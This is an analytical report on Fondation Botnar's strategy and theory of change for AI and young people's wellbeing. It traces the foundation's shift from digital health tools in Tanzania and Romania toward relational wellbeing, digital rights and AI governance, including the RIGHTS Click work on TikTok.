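# Fondation Botnar's strategy and theory of change for AI and young people's wellbeing

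## The foundation and its first strategy: AI tools for children's health, 2017 to early 2020

Fondation Botnar is a charitable foundation in Basel, Switzerland, that funds work on the health and wellbeing of children and young people, mostly in cities in low- and middle-income countries. The foundation added artificial intelligence to its strategy in 2018 as a tool for children's health care. It later became concerned with young people's rights and with rules for AI.

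Marcela Botnar set up Fondation Botnar in 2003 to continue the philanthropy that she and her late husband had begun, according to an early version of the foundation's home page. A bequest in 2015 greatly enlarged its assets, which stood at CHF 3.3 billion at the end of 2018, according to its *Annual Report 2018*. The foundation did not have much of an organisation until 2017, when the board recruited Stefan Germann as chief executive and created a management office. The team had 15 members by the end of 2018, and new grant commitments rose from CHF 43 million in 2017 to CHF 157 million in 2018.

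### The argument of 2018

A theory of change describes the steps by which an organisation expects its actions to lead to the results it wants, and the assumptions behind each step. The 2018 annual report contains elements of one, spread across interviews and project descriptions.

The first strategy was a response to a shortage of health workers. Siddhartha Jha, then the foundation's manager for AI and digital programmes, cited a World Health Organization figure of 7.2 million missing health workers and expected the gap to reach 18 million by 2030. The plan was to fill part of this gap with digital health, the use of software, data and connected devices in health care and public health. Mobile networks already covered 93% of the world's population, and 60% of people in low- and middle-income countries had a phone contract. With a tool on a phone or tablet, health workers could recognise severe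 cases faster and more accurately and refer them to the right facility, and patients could get guidance when no doctor was available. This was expected to improve children's health. In *The Future Now For Children Worldwide*, his slides for a United Nations workshop in September 2018, Jha even envisaged "accessible, affordable health care for everyone". Education was to follow in a second phase.

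The premise that health workers are scarce is sound, though estimates of the shortage vary. Ada Health (2019), a company that the foundation funded, used a different forecast, a shortage of 12.9 million workers by 2035. In Tanzania, the health service had about half the staff it needed. The argument could fail at its later steps. The tool has to give good advice where people use it, and staff have to use it properly. The facility that receives a referred child also has to be able to treat that child, despite facing the same staff shortage. Jha conceded some of this in the annual report, where he wrote that tools could "partially compensate" for missing staff, and that no tool would work unless it fitted local needs and communities helped find the solution.

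### Secondary cities and Learning Hubs

The strategy focused these tools on secondary cities, which are medium-sized, fast-growing cities that are neither capitals nor megacities. The foundation chose them mainly because they were neglected. Development organisations tended to work either in large cities or in the countryside, and investment went to capitals while, in the words of Fondation Botnar's *Our approach*, "the smaller ones are forgotten". The foundation also expected 70% of all children to live in urban areas by 2050, and hoped for economies of scale from digital services in places where many young people live close together.

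The foundation planned "Learning Hubs" in selected secondary cities. In these local networks, authorities, companies, researchers and charities would agree on priorities, try out research findings and develop their own solutions, with the foundation as facilitator. Preparations for the first hub began in Tanga, Tanzania, with a meeting of local authorities and non-governmental organisations in November 2018. Tanga later became a site of the foundation's OurCity programme.

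Romania and Tanzania were the priority countries, and nine others were candidates: Colombia, Ecuador, Ghana, Senegal, India, Egypt, Morocco, Indonesia and Vietnam. Fondation Botnar considered young people's needs, a country's readiness for digital innovation, its government's ability to sustain and extend a proven solution, and its influence on the region, with special attention to secondary cities. Two of those criteria favour countries where a pilot is likely to grow, which are not necessarily the countries where children are worst off.

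### The money in 2018

The board approved 45 grants worth CHF 57.48 million in 2018. According to Fondation Botnar, 98% of them fell into three focus areas: AI and digital health, growing urban environments, and child and adolescent health and wellbeing. That percentage is a poor measure of the foundation's focus on AI, because the third area could include almost anything a children's charity might fund. The 2018 list includes grants for a tuberculosis vaccine at Oxford, drinking water in Madagascar and an operating theatre in India.

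Four large grants are clearly for digital health. Ada Health received CHF 7.20 million, a Swiss-Tanzanian research group CHF 6.98 million for electronic decision trees, a consultancy CHF 5.03 million for a digital health system in Kibaha, Tanzania, and the NGO D-tree International CHF 4.77 million for its work in Zanzibar. They total about CHF 24 million, or two-fifths of the year's grants. All four concern Tanzania wholly or in part.

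Separately, the foundation committed CHF 100 million over ten years, more than the 45 grants combined, to the Botnar Research Centre for Child Health. The University of Basel and ETH Zurich founded the centre in 2018 to develop new methods and digital innovations for paediatrics.

### Ada Health: a symptom checker in Swahili and Romanian

People enter their symptoms in Ada's app and get a list of possible conditions, with advice on what to do next. The partners announced Swahili and Romanian versions in Fondation Botnar's *Bringing AI-powered Healthcare to East Africa and Romania* (2018) and projected that these would reach two million people within three years.

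The software uses an older kind of AI than today's language models. *Investigating the Potential for Clinical Decision Support in Sub-Saharan Africa With AFYA* (Schmude, Salim and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a Bayesian network built on a knowledge base written by doctors. Such a network stores estimates of how likely each symptom is given each disease. Every answer makes some diseases more likely and others less likely, and the program then chooses the most informative next question.

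Besides translating the app into Swahili, Ada Health adjusted 160 disease models to conditions common in East Africa, such as malaria and HIV, with help from Muhimbili University in Dar es Salaam. Many medical terms have no real Swahili equivalent. The word for inflammation, *inflamesheni*, means little to someone who knows no English, so the app adds an explanation in brackets. The Romanian version, which Ada launched on the same day in November 2019, had 20 adapted models.

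Ada had performed well elsewhere before it was introduced in Tanzania. Schmude and colleagues cite a comparison of 12 symptom checkers in which Ada's first suggestion was correct in 72% of cases, against an average of 37.7%. Its advice on urgency was correct in 64%, which put it third. But they warn against assuming that results from high-income countries apply elsewhere, because the underlying medical data and the training of health workers differ.

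The foundation's research funding paid for their own study, which was meant to help close that gap. In a busy district hospital in Dar es Salaam, clinicians with less training than doctors were to use a prototype of Ada with at least 50 patients. In one arm, the clinician would list likely diagnoses before seeing Ada's suggestions and then revise the list. In the other, the clinician would see Ada's suggestions first. A panel of doctors would judge the lists. This design could show whether Ada changes a clinician's diagnosis, but not whether patients recover sooner. The authors, most of whom had worked for Ada or held a stake in it, described the sample as too small to settle even whether Ada changes diagnoses.

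They planned to finish the analysis by the end of June 2022. Syfrah's copy of the study's registry entry lists two protocols as related publications but no paper with results. On its *Ada Health* project page, Fondation Botnar repeats the figure of two million as a projection and gives no count of the people reached.

Better evidence on Ada comes from an April 2026 observational study in Portugal, cited by Ada Health. In it, users of the healthcare provider CUF's online platform went on to more appropriate care after an Ada assessment. The platform also let them book the service they needed, and Ada attributes the effect to the assessment and booking together, but bookable care is scarce in a Tanzanian district with too few clinicians.

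### D-tree in Zanzibar: a phone for the health worker

In D-tree's model, a community health worker, a local volunteer who visits families at home, uses a phone app that guides each visit according to government guidelines. If a pregnant woman has one of the listed risk factors, the app flags that she should give birth in a hospital, and the volunteer helps her plan for it. The software is rule-based, meaning that people wrote the rules in advance and the same answers always produce the same advice. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, was an addition. In *Machine learning for maternal health*, for example, Fredriksson, Fulcher and colleagues (2022) predicted where women in the programme would give birth.

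*The Journey of Zanzibar's Digitally Enabled Community Health Program to National Scale* (Layer, Slim and colleagues, 2023) traces the programme from its start in 2010. Between 2012 and 2018 the pilot supported 400 volunteers, who cared for more than 80,000 pregnant women. In 2018 Zanzibar's government adopted the programme, and the foundation became one of its funders. The government extended it to all 11 districts between July 2019 and August 2021. By March 2023 it had registered more than 1.5 million people, nearly 80% of the population. Reaching that scale, which few digital health pilots do, took more than a decade and a series of donors.

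The programme's effect on health is much harder to determine. The share of women giving birth in a health facility rose from 64% in 2015 to 85% in 2022. Stunting (low height for age) among children under five fell from 30.4% to 17.6% over the same period. Layer and colleagues, several of them D-tree staff, write that they cannot attribute the reductions to the programme but are confident it played a role.

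These results warrant more caution. The 85% covers only women whom the programme had registered, whereas the 64% comes from a general household survey. Layer and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey in which 20% of children were stunted. If the surveys are comparable, most of the fall in stunting came before the national rollout began.

A randomised trial of a similar tool in rural Tanzania gives a better estimate of the phone's effect because women in both groups received home visits. Researchers assigned health workers in 32 villages to use either a smartphone or a paper protocol during the visits, then surveyed 572 women. *Impact of smartphone-assisted prenatal home visits on women's use of facility delivery* reports that 74% of mothers in the smartphone villages gave birth in a health facility or on the way to one, against 63% in the paper villages. The benefit also depends on volunteers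 entering accurate data. *Errors in estimated gestational ages reduce the likelihood of health facility deliveries*, a cohort study of the Zanzibar pilot, links wrong estimates of how far a pregnancy had advanced to fewer births in health facilities.

Running the national programme cost about US$2.73 million a year, or $1.70 per head, by the health ministry's 2022 calculation. The government was paying $0.30 of the $1.70 and donors the rest. The plan was for the government to take over the full cost by the end of 2026.

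### ePOCT+: the strongest evidence

The grant for electronic decision trees led to ePOCT+, a tablet-based tool for staff who treat sick children in primary care. In its annual report, the foundation described the project as the validation of an "AI-enhanced diagnostic algorithm", but the tool the researchers later tested was rule-based. They built it from earlier algorithms, clinical guidelines and the advice of expert panels. It prompts the clinician to check certain symptoms and run certain tests, then proposes a diagnosis and treatment, which the clinician may overrule.

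*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian health facilities to ePOCT+ or usual care and followed 44,306 consultations over 11 months. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of first consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% under usual care, an adjusted difference of 46.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35.2 to 57.6). Children did no worse with ePOCT+, as 3.7% failed to improve or had an unplanned hospital stay within a week, compared with 3.8% under usual care.

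This is a large effect. Staff did not complete the consultation in ePOCT+ for almost a quarter of the children in the intervention facilities, but when Tan and colleagues counted all of these children as having received an antibiotic, the difference was still 34.2 percentage points. A more important limitation is that the facilities received a package that included a blood test for inflammation, a device for measuring blood oxygen, and regular mentoring with feedback on prescribing, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the software alone. Another is that the trial was designed to show that recovery was no worse. Deaths were too rare to compare, with nine in one group and eleven in the other. The benefit lies in slowing antibiotic resistance, which was not part of the foundation's 2018 case for digital tools.

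Finding and referring severe cases was part of that argument, and the results there are mixed. Clinicians using ePOCT+ recorded a severe diagnosis in 3.6% of cases, against 2.6% under usual care, and after adjustment they were about twice as likely to refer a child to hospital. Yet only 17% of the referred children whom the researchers could follow up were admitted, about the same as under usual care (20%). It is unclear whether families did not go to the hospital or hospitals saw no need to admit the children. Either way, the additional referrals did not clearly improve treatment.

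In a smaller study within the trial, *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024), observers watched 450 consultations in 18 of the facilities. Clinicians with ePOCT+ checked 46.4% of 14 major symptoms and signs, against 26.3% without it, an adjusted difference of 15.1 percentage points. They asked about convulsions, a danger sign, in only a third of consultations. The software requires an answer on convulsions before the user can continue, and staff used it from start to finish in 95% of the observed consultations, so many must have entered an answer without asking the question. Prompting staff to check for severe illness does not ensure that they do, and the records the tool collects may be less reliable than they appear.

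Three of the trial's five districts were rural and two, including the city of Mbeya, were semi-urban, so the findings come only partly from the kind of place the strategy was about. The tool has since spread, and James (2025), in *New digital tool speeds up paediatric diagnosis*, reported more than 300,000 consultations in Tanzania and Rwanda with the software behind ePOCT+.

The nearest comparison for AI in the current sense is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study with no evident connection to the foundation. Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya, gave some of its clinicians a language model that reviewed their decisions. The study found that they made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Here too, the result required a tool that fitted the clinic's routine and an active effort to get staff to use it. The study supports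 the foundation's 2018 hunch that AI could help overstretched clinicians, but it tested a technology that the foundation's first grants did not involve.

### The 2020 call for frontier technology

Before the ePOCT+ trial enrolled its first patient, the foundation opened a CHF 10 million call for projects using AI, digital tools and data platforms, which it grouped as "frontier technologies". According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, applications were due by 27 March 2020, and projects had to request at least CHF 200,000 and run for two to five years. Those with several sites had to spend at least half their budget in the eleven countries on the 2018 list, with India now narrowed to Rajasthan or Odisha. Education, the second phase of the 2018 plan, was now one of the call's two themes, under the name "inclusive and participatory learning". The other theme was prevention, which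 meant using data to act on the social, environmental and behavioural causes of ill health.

The conditions show how the foundation's idea of a good technology project was changing. Applicants had to explain what the technology would add to the project's purpose and plan a baseline measurement. They also had to set out a pathway to impact, for instance through a theory of change, and give young people a strong voice in design and implementation. The lead applicant had to be a non-profit organisation, public institution or university registered in the country where the work would take place, so a company like Ada could take part only in a supporting role.

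## From AI tools to relationships, rights and rules, 2020 to 2023

The foundation revised its strategy in the same year as the frontier technology call. Germann and Flavia Bustreo, the board's new vice chair, explained the changes in *Learning and adapting for impact*. The foundation adopted relational wellbeing, the view that wellbeing arises from people's relationships with one another, with institutions and with their surroundings. It also set out to strengthen digital governance, meaning the rules, principles and regulations that shape how people build and use digital technology, data and AI.

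Germann and Bustreo drew their reasons mostly from the foundation's work in cities. Young people in Tanga and in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, had helped shape the OurCity programme, and the two wanted other projects to work the same way. They also argued that the pandemic had exposed inequalities that called for new approaches. They did not suggest the health tools of 2018 had disappointed, and it was too early to tell because the ePOCT+ trial had not begun. AI stayed in the strategy as one objective among several. Fondation Botnar's *Request for Expression of Interest Strategic Learning and Evaluation System* (2020) lists it alongside direct work with young people, support for organisations that can change city systems, and venture philanthropy, which means investing charitable money in early-stage companies for social benefit.

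Germann regarded the new strategy as open to change. In an interview for Fondation Botnar's *Our Year Annual Report 2020*, he called strategy a "fluid, iterative process" and said the foundation would not talk about three-year strategies or five-year plans. This approach suits a funder that expects to learn as it goes, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the foundation to specific results by specific dates.

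The revision also changed how the foundation gave money and who reviewed applications. Small "one-off" grants became "special purpose" grants. The foundation also offered larger grants for research and implementation, strategic partnerships, co-funding with other foundations, and investments in social businesses. Four committees now supported the board, covering audit and risk, staff and organisation, investment, and philanthropy. The philanthropy committee reviewed applications in place of an Expert Commission, which the foundation dissolved at the end of 2020. Five of the commission's seven members came from outside the board, whereas all four members of the philanthropy committee were board members. Outside experts, including many from the old commission, kept an advisory role.

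The grants of 2020 show the new direction more clearly than the article does. Apart from grants for the COVID-19 response, the three largest on the foundation's list went to I-DAIR, a research collaboration on AI and digital health (CHF 7 million), to Transform Health, a coalition that campaigns on digital health policy (USD 5 million), and to a chair and programme in child and youth rights at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem (USD 4.35 million). In 2018, the largest digital grants had paid for tools that patients or health workers would use themselves.

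### Relational wellbeing

The foundation took its idea of wellbeing from Sarah White, a development researcher at the University of Bath. *Relational Wellbeing* (White, 2015) drew together the work of scholars who had reached similar views independently, mostly through research in the Global South. White describes the result as a family of approaches rather than a single theory.

White criticizes the usual way of studying subjective wellbeing, in which researchers ask large numbers of people to rate how satisfied or happy they are, then look for statistical links with income, culture or marital status. These researchers treat the personal and cultural meanings of such words as "noise" and try to filter them out to make the data comparable. White wants to study those meanings and understand how people see their lives in terms as near as possible to their own. Germann used almost the same words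 in 2020 to describe what the foundation wanted to learn from young people.

People who are asked what wellbeing means rarely talk only about themselves. A man in a Zambian village told researchers that the most essential thing was enough food for himself "and also his family". A woman in an Indian village, asked about harmony at home, said there was harmony now because the family was better off. From many such answers, White concludes that material circumstances, relationships and feelings make up wellbeing together, and that separating them distorts all three. White also describes wellbeing more as a process that personal, social and environmental conditions keep reshaping than as a state that somebody reaches.

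Relationships are not always good for people. *Exploring the Relational in Relational Wellbeing* (2023), by White and Shreya Jha, describes them as both supportive and ambivalent, and as channels of power. Its main case is a network of families in rural Zambia in which children move between birth and foster parents. There, a gain in one dimension of wellbeing can mean a loss in another. White and Jha wrote the article partly to answer repeated criticism that the word "relational" was being used in too many ways. They agreed with the criticism and listed five uses of the word.

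The main implication for a funder is that it should work on the conditions around a person as well as on the person. A symptom checker gives one user better information. A funder taking a relational approach would also consider whether the user's family can pay for the journey to a clinic, who at home decides whether to go, and how the staff treat people like them. The approach also gives a funder a reason to involve young people throughout a project, since outsiders cannot know in advance what living well means to them. Germann and Bustreo drew this second conclusion explicitly.

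White also cites a warning from a study of local government in northern England that local wellbeing projects can make residents responsible for their own wellbeing and so distract from national policies that undermine it. This risk applies to Fondation Botnar, whose projects often train young people to improve their own cities.

Fondation Botnar defines wellbeing more loosely than White does. In *Wellbeing*, the foundation credits White and Shreya Jha but defines wellbeing as "having autonomy over our lives, our experiences, and our emotions". This definition doesn't mention close ties or duties to others, though autonomy can be compatible with both. It also locates wellbeing in the individual, which White thinks is a mistake other researchers have made.

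### The difficulty of measuring it

If wellbeing means something different in every place, a funder may never know whether it has improved. White answers a version of this objection, that relational wellbeing seems less "policy-ready" than its rivals. White replies in part that numbers influence policy less than their advocates hope, and that governments have collected many indicators nobody uses. A simple diagram of the dimensions of wellbeing can help a community discuss what matters to it and where it can act, and the discussion may produce indicators that people care about. White adds that anyone who plans or judges a programme needs to know how people are doing and why, which they cannot learn from a satisfaction score. White concedes that the method needs skilled facilitators and that findings from one place may not be comparable with those from another.

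This reply is convincing about designing programmes but much less so about evaluating them. A group discussion in Tanga can reveal what young people there lack, but not whether they would have been worse off without the foundation's money. Finding that out requires comparing them with a group that did not receive the money, and measuring the same thing in the same way in both.

White and Shreya Jha have a stronger argument against scoring areas of life separately, a common way of measuring wellbeing, because it draws on problems with their own questionnaire. When they asked about family relationships, people answered about money ("How can there be harmony in the house when there is no rice?"). Answers about quite different worries also tended to correlate, which suggested that people were reporting how anxious they felt in general. These are good reasons to distrust the labels on such scores,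 but they do not rule out measuring wellbeing in some other way.

The foundation settled on a compromise, which Marcus Jenal, its lead for strategic learning and evaluation, described on the website of Itad, a consultancy that was helping to develop the plan. He wrote that the foundation could not set universal targets in advance, because better wellbeing might look different in Vietnam than in Tanzania. In some places where it worked, however, it would track young people's wellbeing over time with established academic measures, ideally chosen with local organisations. A database would hold other evidence, from commissioned evaluations to young people's own stories, and staff and board members would spend more time where the projects took place.

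Fondation Botnar had been using the relational approach for three years when u'GOOD, a programme to research its value, began in December 2023. According to the foundation's *Our Year 2023 Annual Report*, it launched the programme with two South African research bodies and committed USD 10.2 million to it. *Relational working in practice* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as understanding the value of the approach for studying and improving young people's wellbeing, through 23 projects in nine countries. An evidence review, *What distinct opportunities could relational wellbeing as framework offer* (2026), still calls the framework "emergent".

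### A different case for AI

The 2018 argument started from a shortage of health workers, and the main danger was that a tool would not work or would not suit the people using it. From 2020 Fondation Botnar also worried about who controlled the data, who benefited and who made the rules, even when tools worked as intended. In its 2020 annual report, the foundation wrote that the benefits of digital technology in health would be equally shared only with "caution and public-private collaboration". It remained enthusiastic, and still described itself as an investor in "scalable artificial intelligence and digital innovations".

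The International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative, or I-DAIR, reflected the enthusiasm and the caution. Its incubation phase began in October 2020 at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, with Amandeep Singh Gill as chief executive. I-DAIR called itself "a distributed CERN for digital health", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share. It wanted researchers in richer and poorer countries to form one network and develop digital tools and other resources as global public goods. It planned demonstration projects in ten areas, including models that follow an epidemic in real time and a global map of research. The foundation gave the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne a further CHF 5 million for the work on epidemics.

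In its terms of reference for an evaluation of I-DAIR, Fondation Botnar (2020) mentioned three themes for a launch in 2022: federated research, in which data are analysed where they are stored; the inclusion of researchers and entrepreneurs from the Global South; and an "Impact Fund". I-DAIR was also to lay the foundations for a "trusted and neutral space" for AI in health.

I-DAIR, a collaboration that the foundation had funded to produce shared research tools, signed a memorandum of understanding with the World Health Organization in 2022. In 2023 it became HealthAI, a Geneva-based agency that helps governments build the capacity to regulate AI in health. The foundation was making a similar shift towards regulation.

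Transform Health was concerned with rules from early on. The coalition campaigns for the responsible use of digital technology to achieve universal health coverage, under which everyone can get the care they need without financial hardship, by 2030. In April 2022 it launched eight Health Data Governance Principles, in three groups:

- To protect people, those who handle health data should protect communities as well as individuals, build trust in data systems and keep data secure.
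- To promote health value, they should use data to improve health systems, make it possible to share data between systems, and support innovation.
- To prioritise equity, they should spread the benefits fairly and establish people's rights over data.

Including communities matters because data can harm a group even when nobody can identify its members, for instance if an insurer learns that a neighbourhood has a high rate of some disease. But principles this general leave the hard choices to governments. A country that endorses both easier sharing and stricter protection still has to decide how much of each it wants, because the two often conflict.

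The clearest sign of uptake is in Kenya, which passed a Digital Health Act in 2023. In Fondation Botnar's *Our Year 2023*, Allan Maleche of KELIN, a member of the Kenyan coalition, calls the act "an advocacy win" and points to section 36, on people's right to access their own health information. Maleche writes that the section "reiterates" this right, so the gain seems to be that a law on digital health now restates it. It is also hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to the act, because the account comes from the campaigners. Internationally, the foundation reports that several health ministries worked with Transform Health at the World Health Assembly and backed stronger governance of health data, though this is less than adopting the principles. The coalition grew to 215 partners in 65 countries, according to Fondation Botnar's *Our Year Annual Report 2024* (2025), and the foundation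 renewed its support with CHF 7.6 million for 2024 to 2026.

Other grants supported work on rights and governance. In 2023 the foundation awarded GBP 5.3 million to a University of Warwick project on how young adults experience empowerment and discrimination online, and what kind of digital governance would protect their rights. It gave a further CHF 4.6 million to the Digital Transformations for Health Lab at the University of Geneva, which works on the governance of health data and technology. But the foundation still funded health technology. In the same year it promised another CHF 50 million to the Basel Research Centre for Child Health, the renamed Botnar centre, whose expansion included six professorships in digital health for children. It also gave USD 4.98 million to Afya-Tek, a digital health programme in Tanzania.

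Germann wrote in a letter for Fondation Botnar's *Annual Report Our Year 2022* that young people, as the first fully digital generation, were "especially susceptible" to the risks of rapid AI development, "such as involuntary data collection, cyberbullying, online abuse, and exposure to explicit content". Germann argued that technology therefore had to rest on human rights, and named the foundation's RIGHTS Click partnership with Amnesty International as work towards that.

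The letter makes a thin argument about AI. Bullying, abuse and explicit content are problems of the internet in general, and Germann did not explain what AI adds to them, though it can make abusive material easier to produce and spread. Collecting data without consent is more closely connected to AI, since many AI systems depend on large amounts of personal data. The letter matters more for showing how the foundation's thinking had changed. In 2018 the foundation had presented young people mainly as patients whom AI could help, but it now also recognized that AI could harm them.

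### The first independent evaluation

In the same annual report, Germann said that in 2023 the foundation would reflect on an external evaluation of its first five years. Marcel Tanner, who chaired the philanthropy committee, and Alexander Schulze, the chief programme officer, write in *Refining our strategic direction* that the foundation commissioned this evaluation, its first independent one, in 2022. The evaluation reviewed the foundation's strategy, management, grantmaking processes and results to date, to inform the next strategy and improve how the foundation made grants, learned and evaluated its work.

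The foundation received the report in 2023 but does not appear to have published it. Its own accounts describe what came next, but do not name the evaluators or list their recommendations. During 2023 the management office and board narrowed the strategy to more specific themes and fewer countries, and consulted some young people about it. The foundation had made participation central to its idea of wellbeing, but Tanner and Schulze acknowledge that this consultation "was limited".

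Readers therefore cannot tell whether the evaluators recommended the narrower focus, or what they thought of the investments in AI and digital health. Fondation Botnar's *Pathways to young people’s wellbeing* (2024), the strategy that followed, opens by remarking that philanthropists have come to question "the problem-solving potential of linear interventions". This could be a lesson from the foundation's own projects or a view common among funders at the time. Publishing the report, or even a summary of its recommendations, would have settled the matter. It would also have been in keeping with the transparency and accountability that Germann and Bustreo had called central to all of the foundation's work.

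Germann left at the end of 2023, after seven years as the foundation's first chief executive, and Schulze took over in the interim. The new strategy covers six years, longer than the five-year plans Germann had ruled out.

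## The 2024 strategy to 2030 and its theory of change

Fondation Botnar released *Pathways to young people's wellbeing* in June 2024 to guide its work until 2030. The strategy covers two areas. In biomedical research, the foundation funds two independent bodies, the Basel Research Centre for Child Health and the Botnar Institute of Immune Engineering. The rest of its work concerns what it calls the "urban and digital spaces" where young people live, learn and meet, and has four themes: cities, digital technology, mental health and public education.

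Six working principles apply throughout the strategy: relational wellbeing, a systems view, long-term partnerships, evidence and collective learning, human rights, and meaningful youth participation, which means young people share in decisions as well as giving opinions. The foundation lists six ways of working: research, practical projects, policy work, venture philanthropy, engagement with other organisations, and communications.

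### The reasoning about AI, step by step

The strategy has no diagram or chapter called a theory of change. This seems to be partly a matter of principle, because Fondation Botnar wants to move away from "linear models" that assume predictable causes and effects. It prefers models that allow for interacting causes and unexpected results. But for each theme it states some assumptions, the changes it wants and the actions it will take. Any chain that connects them is a reconstruction from these parts. For digital technology and AI, it runs roughly as follows:

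1. Technology and AI can widen young people's access to health care, education and social connection.
2. They also bring loss of privacy, biased data, targeted marketing and a lack of accountability. Access is unequal, which particularly disadvantages girls and young women.
3. Governance therefore decides who gains. The foundation calls it "essential" both for spreading the benefits to everyone and for preventing harm.
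4. Governance improves when researchers document the effects, governments have the capacity to regulate, and young people know their rights and press for them.
5. Under better rules, and with tools they can afford, more young people benefit and fewer come to harm.

The third step is the main departure from 2018, when the foundation's case rested on good tools that health workers would use properly.

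The foundation lists five actions and four intended changes for this theme but does not say which action should produce which change. The most natural matching is this:

| Action | What it involves | Intended change it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Promote digital rights and literacy | Teaching young people about their rights and the risks | Young people have more say over their digital lives |
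| Support digital public goods and venture philanthropy | Openly licensed software, data and AI models, and investments in start-ups, especially in health and education | Fairer access to services |
| Increase the evidence base | Research on the effects of technology and AI in the focus countries, and help with international standards | Organisations learn together and align their plans |
| Support laws and regulation | Enforceable rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, content moderation and platform accountability | Stronger governance based on human rights |
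| Imagine other digital futures | Public debate in which young people describe the technology they want | Young people have more say over their digital lives |

Two of the four changes are modest as worded. The foundation wants "increased collaborative efforts" towards better governance frameworks and "collective efforts" at joint learning, both of which could happen without any government passing or enforcing a law.

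The second action combines two quite different approaches, digital public goods and start-ups. Digital public goods are for people the market does not serve because they cannot pay, while a start-up eventually needs paying customers. The foundation regards the two as complementary, and they may be, for instance if a company sells a service built on open software. An open licence makes the software free, but somebody still has to pay for devices, training and support.

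In this strategy, AI governance covers rights, data and platform accountability. The foundation says "GPT4 and beyond" will magnify existing trends at a pace "hardly predictable today". It does not discuss alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) or the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Both would affect young people too, but the foundation's partners and experience are in other fields.

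### Where young people and cities come in

The foundation wants young people to participate because it regards participation as their right, expects them to know what they need, and hopes they will hold governments and companies to account. It also writes that the quality of their participation in the digital space makes up a large part of their wellbeing.

This last claim fits the relational approach, but it makes the effect of participation harder to test. If participation is part of wellbeing, a project that involves young people improves their wellbeing by definition, even if nothing else in their lives changes. To learn whether participation helps in other ways, an evaluator would have to separately measure outcomes such as mental health or whether the young people got the service they asked for.

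The city theme concerns intermediary cities, which the foundation called secondary cities in 2018. Young people are to help plan public spaces, improve food systems and form partnerships with local authorities. One of the theme's six actions is to invest in technology that residents have fair access to.

The causal chain is shorter here because a city council can often act on a request itself. Fondation Botnar's account of 2024 describes AI&Me, a project in Pleiku, Vietnam, in which young people used an app to report dangerous roads. The city then became the first in the country to introduce 30 km/h zones around schools. An outsider can check that a speed limit exists, though the number of children injured would be a better measure.

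### RIGHTS Click: from research to regulation

The foundation's partnership with Amnesty International shows how the digital chain is supposed to work. *Protecting the digital rights of children, young adults* (Germann, 2022) put the investment at £8.5 million over six years. The first phase was to produce research and policy recommendations in Argentina, Kenya, the Philippines and Ukraine. In the second, young people would learn about digital risks and take their demands to governments and technology companies. Fondation Botnar's *RIGHTS Click* page now gives the period as 2022 to 2028 and no longer lists Ukraine. The programme began two years before the strategy, so the strategy partly describes, in general terms, work the foundation was already funding.

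The research step is well documented. Amnesty International's *We are totally exposed* (2023) reports a survey of 550 people aged 13 to 24 in 45 countries. Among the 112 who agreed to have their answers published, 74% checked social media more than they wanted to. Amnesty announced further research under RIGHTS Click. In November 2023, it published a study of TikTok's "For You" feed, an endless stream of videos that an AI system selects for each user.

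For Amnesty International's *Driven Into the Darkness* (2023), researchers set up automated accounts in Kenya and the United States that posed as 13-year-olds. They programmed some accounts to rewatch videos related to mental health and skip the rest. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos TikTok showed these accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as it showed accounts not programmed this way. The researchers also reviewed 540 videos by hand and found that the potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth.

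This is good evidence of how the feed responds to a user who lingers on sad videos, but it cannot show how many teenagers use TikTok this way or how much the videos worsen their mental health. On those questions, Amnesty relied on other studies and what young people told it. *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty International's follow-up in France, found that the problem remained two years later. Researchers ran three accounts by hand, and within three to four hours the feed was showing videos that romanticised suicide.

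The activism is also well documented, mostly through counts. In April 2024, more than 100 activists from 45 countries attended, in Buenos Aires and online, a youth summit that Amnesty International (2024) called a cornerstone of the programme. Thirteen "Digital Rights Champions" spoke for the programme at international meetings. In Kenya, child and youth organisations formed an alliance that campaigns for better digital policies, according to Amnesty International Kenya's *Who We Are*. The #FixTikTok petition, which the foundation counts as part of RIGHTS Click, asked TikTok to stop targeting advertisements at younger users worldwide and to stop personalising their feeds by default. Amnesty International's *Make TikTok safer for children and young people* reports that more than 170,000 people signed it. Campaigners delivered it to TikTok's Dublin office in November 2025.

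#### What TikTok did

In letters reproduced in Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025), TikTok disputed that its platform is inherently addictive and said it already used machine learning to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on potentially problematic themes. Amnesty replied that most of TikTok's measures were already in place when Amnesty ran its first tests, and that TikTok offered no evidence of new measures aimed at the feed.

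Amnesty seems to be right about the feed. The letters list some newer features that deal with how long teenagers watch, such as a full-screen reminder to stop after 10 p.m. and a way for parents to block the app at certain times. But Amnesty's main finding was about what the feed shows teenagers.

TikTok made its clearest concession in the United States. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 the company settled a lawsuit by the state for at least $100 million and agreed to let teenagers in Alabama choose a feed without personalisation. This is close to what the petition asked for, but Amnesty wanted personalisation off unless the user chose it. Nothing connects the settlement to the campaign.

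#### What regulators did

The European Commission has gone further. In February 2024 it opened an investigation of TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches this law because repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

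The Commission also wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on signals such as watch time and to use what users say they want to see instead, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). Amnesty recommended almost the same thing in 2023. The finding is not final, and TikTok can still challenge it. The company calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

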